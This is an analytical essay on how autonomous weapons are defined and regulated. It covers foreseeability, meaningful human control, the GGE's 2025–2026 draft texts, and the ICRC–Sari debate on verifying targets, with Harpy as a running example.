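Decision-making autonomy and foreseeability are distinct, and neither determines the other, but they are not fully independent. They probably vary together more often than not, some limits on a weapon affect both, and both describe a use of the weapon rather than the weapon alone. Whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should mention foreseeability is a separate question.

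Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, included unpredictability in his definition of an autonomous weapon. He required that the weapon can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and that it is "sufficiently complex" that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. The first condition is close to the Pentagon's definition. Sparrow added the second to separate merely automatic systems such as Phalanx from weapons whose behaviour people would struggle to explain without talking about the machine's "reasons". His clearest example of such a weapon is one that relies on machine learning.

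This has the advantage of dealing with the old complaint that the functional definition covers a gun from 1980, and it does so without requiring a weapon to understand anything. It also draws attention to weapons that may surprise their users even when nothing has broken.

The drawback is that people would disagree about which weapons the definition covers. Sparrow calls it rough and ready, and does not say how complex a machine must be or how to measure its complexity. He places anti-personnel mines at the bottom of the scale of autonomy, although nobody knows who will step on one, so the uncertainty evidently has to come from the machine's complexity. But Harpy's rule for attacking is simple, and its crew are uncertain mostly because they don't know which radars will be transmitting. On this reading, Harpy might fall outside the definition, even though it is among the existing weapons that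 worry critics most.

If uncertainty from any source counted, Harpy would again be classed as autonomous, but a weapon's classification would then depend on what its crew knew and where it was used. Phalanx would become autonomous when its ship entered a busy strait, and Harpy would stop being autonomous when its crew received a complete list of radars. The same weapon could be autonomous in an army that briefed its crews badly but not in one that briefed them well. A government could also avoid the classification by claiming that its operators knew enough to foresee the results, which outsiders would find very hard to check.

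NATO's definition of an autonomous system avoids these problems only because it qualifies "unpredictable course of action" with the word "potentially". Even a system that always behaves as expected can have a potentially unpredictable course of action, so it is hard to think of a case that the phrase would exclude.

People ought to investigate whether autonomous weapons surprise their operators more than other weapons do. Building unpredictability into the definition would also settle that question in advance, because a weapon that didn't would not count as autonomous. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the others would lose its point, since there would be few or no others.

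A government can get most of the benefit of a foreseeability test by putting it in the rules for using the weapon instead of in the definition. Wood's question in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", would suit such a rule. Phalanx would then count as autonomous, and its crew would have to meet a standard that is easy to meet on an empty sea and harder in a strait. The states in Geneva seem to have taken roughly this approach, since the Chair explained their description without Brazil's condition about time and circumstances, and the group's report deals with anticipated effects elsewhere.

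## Human control and the legal duty to anticipate effects

In the text that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted in September 2026, autonomy determines which weapons the rules cover, and foreseeability helps to determine how armies may use them. The duty to foresee effects also applies to other weapons. An unguided rocket falls outside the description in paragraph 25, but its crew still may not fire it at a town without considering the likely effects.

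Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. This duty to limit effects applies to every attack, so a weapon's autonomy determines only where states add further rules.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually want more than foreseeable effects. In 2013 the group Article 36 proposed that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude people who approve whatever a computer suggests. Roff and Moyes later said such control requires predictable technology, accurate information, people who can judge and intervene in time, and somebody who is accountable. The first two make effects easier to foresee, but a weapon's effects could be perfectly foreseeable even if nobody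 could intervene or nobody was accountable.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and recognise their own moral responsibility for them.

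Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, fails the tracking condition if refugees camp beside its target. Their presence would give its commander a strong reason to call off the attack, but it would not change what the weapon does. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 do not fit the tracing condition well, because their training had left out the system's known errors, though someone further up the chain might have met it.

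Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack. Phalanx could satisfy both on an empty sea with no human in the loop, and a crew could approve every launch and still fail both. The account is therefore more useful than a label such as "human in the loop", but the word "relevant" would be difficult to use in a treaty. Two governments could agree that a weapon must respond to the relevant reasons and disagree about what those are, and no inspector could test its response to all of them.

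### The Geneva formula

The states in Geneva settled on less demanding language. The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. By September 2026 delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". With the words in this order, "human" describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that software may supply some of the control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless read the final report as requiring both human control and human judgment.

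According to the Lieber Institute article by Sari, delegations had repeatedly objected that the formula was vague and that they understood it in different ways. Sari would rather leave the concept open than have the group adopt a shallow definition that misleads states when they work out the details. Russia would leave those details to states permanently. Its delegate called human control important but said that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the week after the experts finished.

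The December text did list measures that give the formula some content:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The users can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without a human, for example by learning in real time.
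- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

People can take most of these measures before launch. Even the deactivation measure doesn't require a supervisor, because a self-destruct timer would satisfy it. A weapon can therefore be under "control" in this sense even if the human is out of the loop from launch to impact.

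### How limits make effects easier to foresee

A hypothetical Harpy mission shows how much planners can do in advance. The crew plan to search 1,000 square kilometres for nine hours and attack any of four types of radar. Staff have checked every radar they know about, but others may arrive or switch on after launch. Suppose that, on average, one unexpected radar appears per 5,000 square kilometres each hour, that the four types are equally common, and that a fifth of the radars are near homes.

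The expected number of matching radars is the rate multiplied by the area, the hours and the share of radars that match. If this number is *m* and the radars appear independently, the chance of at least one match is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. The planners add one limit at a time and keep the earlier ones.

| Limit added | Unexpected radars on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one near homes |
|---|---|---|---|
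| None | 1.8 | 83% | 30% |
| Target type: one type of radar instead of four | 0.45 | 36% | 9% |
| Area: 100 square kilometres | 0.045 | 4% | 0.9% |
| Duration: one hour | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Setting: a region where one radar in 50 is near homes | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

In every row, Harpy selects its own target, and nobody approves the attack or can stop it. But in the last row, the crew can be almost certain that any matching radar Harpy finds is one that staff have already checked. As before, the limits on area and time also leave less for the machine to choose, whereas the change of setting only improves the crew's forecast.

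The calculation is only as accurate as the survey and the rate it uses. If the enemy learns how the weapon works and places radars beside homes, the figure of one in 50 is useless. The limits also make the weapon less likely to find a genuine target, unless planners have some idea where one is.

A limit on the number of engagements adds nothing for Harpy, which can attack only once. For a battery with 20 loitering munitions, a limit of two would cap the worst outcome but would not help the crew predict which two targets the munitions will hit. All these limits depend on the weapon staying within them, which is why the December text combined them with a rule against weapons changing their own missions and a way to end the flight.

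### The Red Cross's proposed ban

Some weapons might remain too unpredictable whatever limits planners set. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used in a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. A weapon that rewrites its targeting rules in flight might fall under this ban because of its design. Harpy could fall under it when searching an unsurveyed city for nine hours, but not on the restricted mission described above. The ban would therefore depend on how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed.

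The nearest equivalent in the GGE's drafts is a ban on using these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The sensible reading is that an attacker must be able to do both. If the ban applied only when users could do neither, a crew could avoid it by limiting Harpy's strikes to a small area, even if they had no idea who lived there.

No draft sets a numerical standard. Since the ban refers to what the law requires, users presumably need to anticipate a weapon's effects well enough to tell military targets from civilian ones and to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Users who forecast ten mistakes on a road may have "anticipated" the effects in the ordinary sense, but their forecast may still show that the attack would be unlawful.

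The ban may add little to existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it, together with the requirements of predictability and reliability, as reflecting and putting into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. The ban's main benefit is probably to make explicit that ignorance of an attack's effects can be a reason not to launch it.

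The ICRC also asked for two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The December text included a looser version of this limit, but it was no longer in the text by July.

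Both requests partly concern how long a judgement made at launch remains valid. Nine hours later, a soldier may have surrendered or been wounded, while a tank will still be a tank. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then returns to civilian use. If a weapon's target profile still includes the bus, the weapon may recognise it correctly and kill civilian passengers.

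The ICRC's rule would stop an army from using autonomous weapons for some lawful attacks, such as an attack on a bus while it carries troops. Defenders of these weapons can object to this, but the army could still attack the bus with a weapon whose pilot chooses the target.

### What survived the last week

The wording on foreseeability changed repeatedly between December 2025 and September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September.

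| Version | Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Human role | Predictability and related terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Use prohibited | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures | None of the four terms, but people must understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects |
| 7 July 2026 | Use prohibited, in paragraph 32 | Human judgement and control, in paragraph 36 | Paragraph 39(c) requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
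| 3 September 2026 | No change announced | Partly rewritten, in paragraphs 35 to 37 | Disputed terms apparently kept in paragraph 39, with added explanations |
| 4 September 2026 | Probably kept | "Control and human judgment", with measures | All four terms removed |

The four terms had already appeared in the June text. Traceability usually means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached a result, and explainability usually means that people can learn the reasons for that result.

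On 3 September the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that paragraph 39 contained terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed in humanitarian law. He does not name them in the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), but he most likely meant these four. He had tried to save the disputed language by explaining what it meant in this context. After seeing the draft, Armenia welcomed its safeguards on reliability, and Switzerland warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. The group seems to have cut the four terms by the following evening, and the package still passed.

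Human Rights Watch confirmed that the final report omitted all four, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Austria complained more generally at the United Nations preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit probably remained in the text. Human Rights Watch did not list it among the deletions, and on the last day Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the provisions worded with "must". The wording may have changed from "it is prohibited" to something like "must not". Paragraph numbers are unreliable, though, because the measure on changing mission parameters seems to have moved from 37(d) on 3 September to 36(d) a day later.

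If the ban survived, it partly makes up for the loss of "predictable" and "reliable", because users usually cannot anticipate what an erratic weapon will do. But the deleted requirement concerned the weapon's functions, which engineers can test before a mission is planned or a crew assigned, so a buyer could have checked whether a weapon met it. Nothing similar makes up for the loss of traceability and explainability. A crew may correctly anticipate one strike, but if the next goes wrong and the weapon keeps no record of why it attacked, investigators would still struggle to find the cause.

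The 3 September revision also weakened the duty to understand these weapons. In den Bosch explained that the text would ensure only that people can understand them, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. The final report apparently kept this approach, since he later told the preparatory meeting that people must be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. The change is realistic but sets a low standard, since even the Patriot crews of 2003 could have understood their system's errors if someone had taught them.

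The group also dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring these weapons. In den Bosch said some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. A text about use is suited to addressing foreseeability, because foreseeability depends on the mission and the crew. It is less suited to weapons that are unpredictable by design, which would be easier to stop before anyone buys them.

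### Türkiye's reservations

Türkiye's insistence that the report created no new obligations was only part of its statement before the adoption. In the United Nations transcript, it also interpreted several of the provisions narrowly:

- "Must" restates duties that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not accept that these passages reflect customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.
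- The measure on mission parameters permits autonomous functions that a human has authorised beforehand, including self-protection and navigation.
- "Control" and "human judgment" set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control in every phase.
- The report does not oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and it leaves legitimate research and development unaffected.

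The ICRC doesn't demand constant control either, since its limits are meant to work before activation. The point about self-protection could have larger consequences. If a drone attacks a radar that has started to track it, Türkiye could say that a human authorised the response before take-off, even if nobody chose that radar.

The reservation about Additional Protocol I also affects the protocol's duty to verify targets. Sari cites the ICRC's study of customary law, which treats that duty as binding on every state. If the study is right, Türkiye is bound by it anyway.

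### Whether users must judge every strike at activation

Under the protocol, attackers must take all feasible steps to check that their target is a military objective. They can do this before firing when a human has chosen the target. The ICRC and Sari disagree about what the duty requires when a weapon finds its own target.

Sari's article for the Lieber Institute summarises the argument in the ICRC's position paper of December 2025:

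1. The law presupposes human judgement in a particular context, so people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine.
2. After activation, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention.
3. People must therefore make these determinations before activation.
4. The attack begins at activation, and users must then be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and period of the operation.

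On this view, the limits on targets, area, duration and situations of use are what make such a judgement realistic.

According to Sari, verification requires the attacker to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one assessed. Sari calls this last step "individuation". Harpy's crew can decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. But they cannot confirm that a particular emitter is such a radar until the weapon has found it, so the duty to verify continues after launch and the machine has to carry out the remaining steps.

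Sari cites several military manuals as evidence that the duty concerns individual targets. Norway's, for example, requires a planned attack to find "the right person". Sari also argues that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own view that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins when Harpy is launched, that information has to be collected in flight, and Sari concludes that in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine collects it.

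Sari adds that, on the ICRC's premises, no one could ever lawfully use an autonomous weapon, because people must make every legal determination before activation and individuation can happen only afterwards. The ICRC does not accept this conclusion, since it wants to ban only some of these weapons.

The ICRC's best answer is that users can sometimes judge every possible strike without knowing which one will happen. If there are three radars in Harpy's area and staff have examined each of them, a human has already verified whichever one Harpy attacks. On an empty sea, Phalanx's crew can similarly judge that any fast object heading for the ship is a threat without having examined it. The law also requires only what is feasible, so a small remaining risk need not make every launch unlawful.

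This answers the charge that the ICRC's view rules out every autonomous weapon, but it has the odd consequence that the most careful users would often fall outside the rules written for autonomous weapons. A crew who have picked out those three radars, for example, may have determined a "specific group of targets", and paragraph 25 would then exclude the weapon.

It also works only if the crew can be confident that no unexamined object will appear. Otherwise, the ICRC would want them to tighten the limits or not launch.

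Sari's best answer to the worry about delegation is that the duty stays with people even if a machine does part of the work. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari would let a system take over a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards. Sari and the ICRC both rely on foreseeability, but Sari asks operators to foresee how well the machine identifies targets, while the ICRC asks users to foresee whether the strikes themselves will be lawful. Sari based this condition for delegation on the June text's requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the states removed ten days after the article appeared.

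The June text also required that a human ensure "assessment of legal obligations". Sari considers it enough for a human to be accountable for the assessment, while the ICRC's approach implies that humans must perform it themselves. The protocol's rule on verification does not expressly reserve each step to people, which supports Sari's view. But a machine that matches signals cannot take account of a legally important fact it cannot sense, so the ICRC's caution is justified on this point.

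### What each view means for Harpy

Under the ICRC's approach, a nine-hour search over a populated region would usually be unlawful even if Harpy never misidentified a radar, because nobody could know at launch what would be near a radar hours later. A one-hour search over a surveyed desert could be lawful, because the targets are military by nature and the crew can judge the surroundings in advance.

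Sari's approach is less permissive than it first seems. The crew may leave it to Harpy to match the signal and pick out the individual radar, but Sari holds that attackers cannot judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. After activation, the weapon must therefore return control to a human and supply the necessary sensor data, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever the attack raises legal questions it cannot handle. Sari thinks current machines cannot make the necessary judgement about civilian harm.

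Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but its seeker detects radar emissions and not the people nearby. A version without a link to an operator therefore could not use any of the three options over a town. Taken strictly, Sari's argument counts more strongly against this weapon than the ICRC's does, because no survey before launch could complete the assessment. This may be too strict, because the rule on proportionality concerns the harm an attacker *expects*, and artillery crews have to form that expectation before they fire.

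The two views differ most over a remote region where staff know which types of radar the enemy has but not where they are, and where a neutral country may operate a similar model. The ICRC would want the crew to rule out the neutral radar before launch. Sari could let them rely on Harpy to tell the two apart if tests had shown it can.

Sari argues that returning control to a human is "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. The objection is serious for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but less serious for an aircraft that can circle for hours. An army that has a version of Harpy with an abort link would need a good reason to send a version without the link over a place where civilians might appear. But the link would help only if it also showed the operator what was around the target radar.
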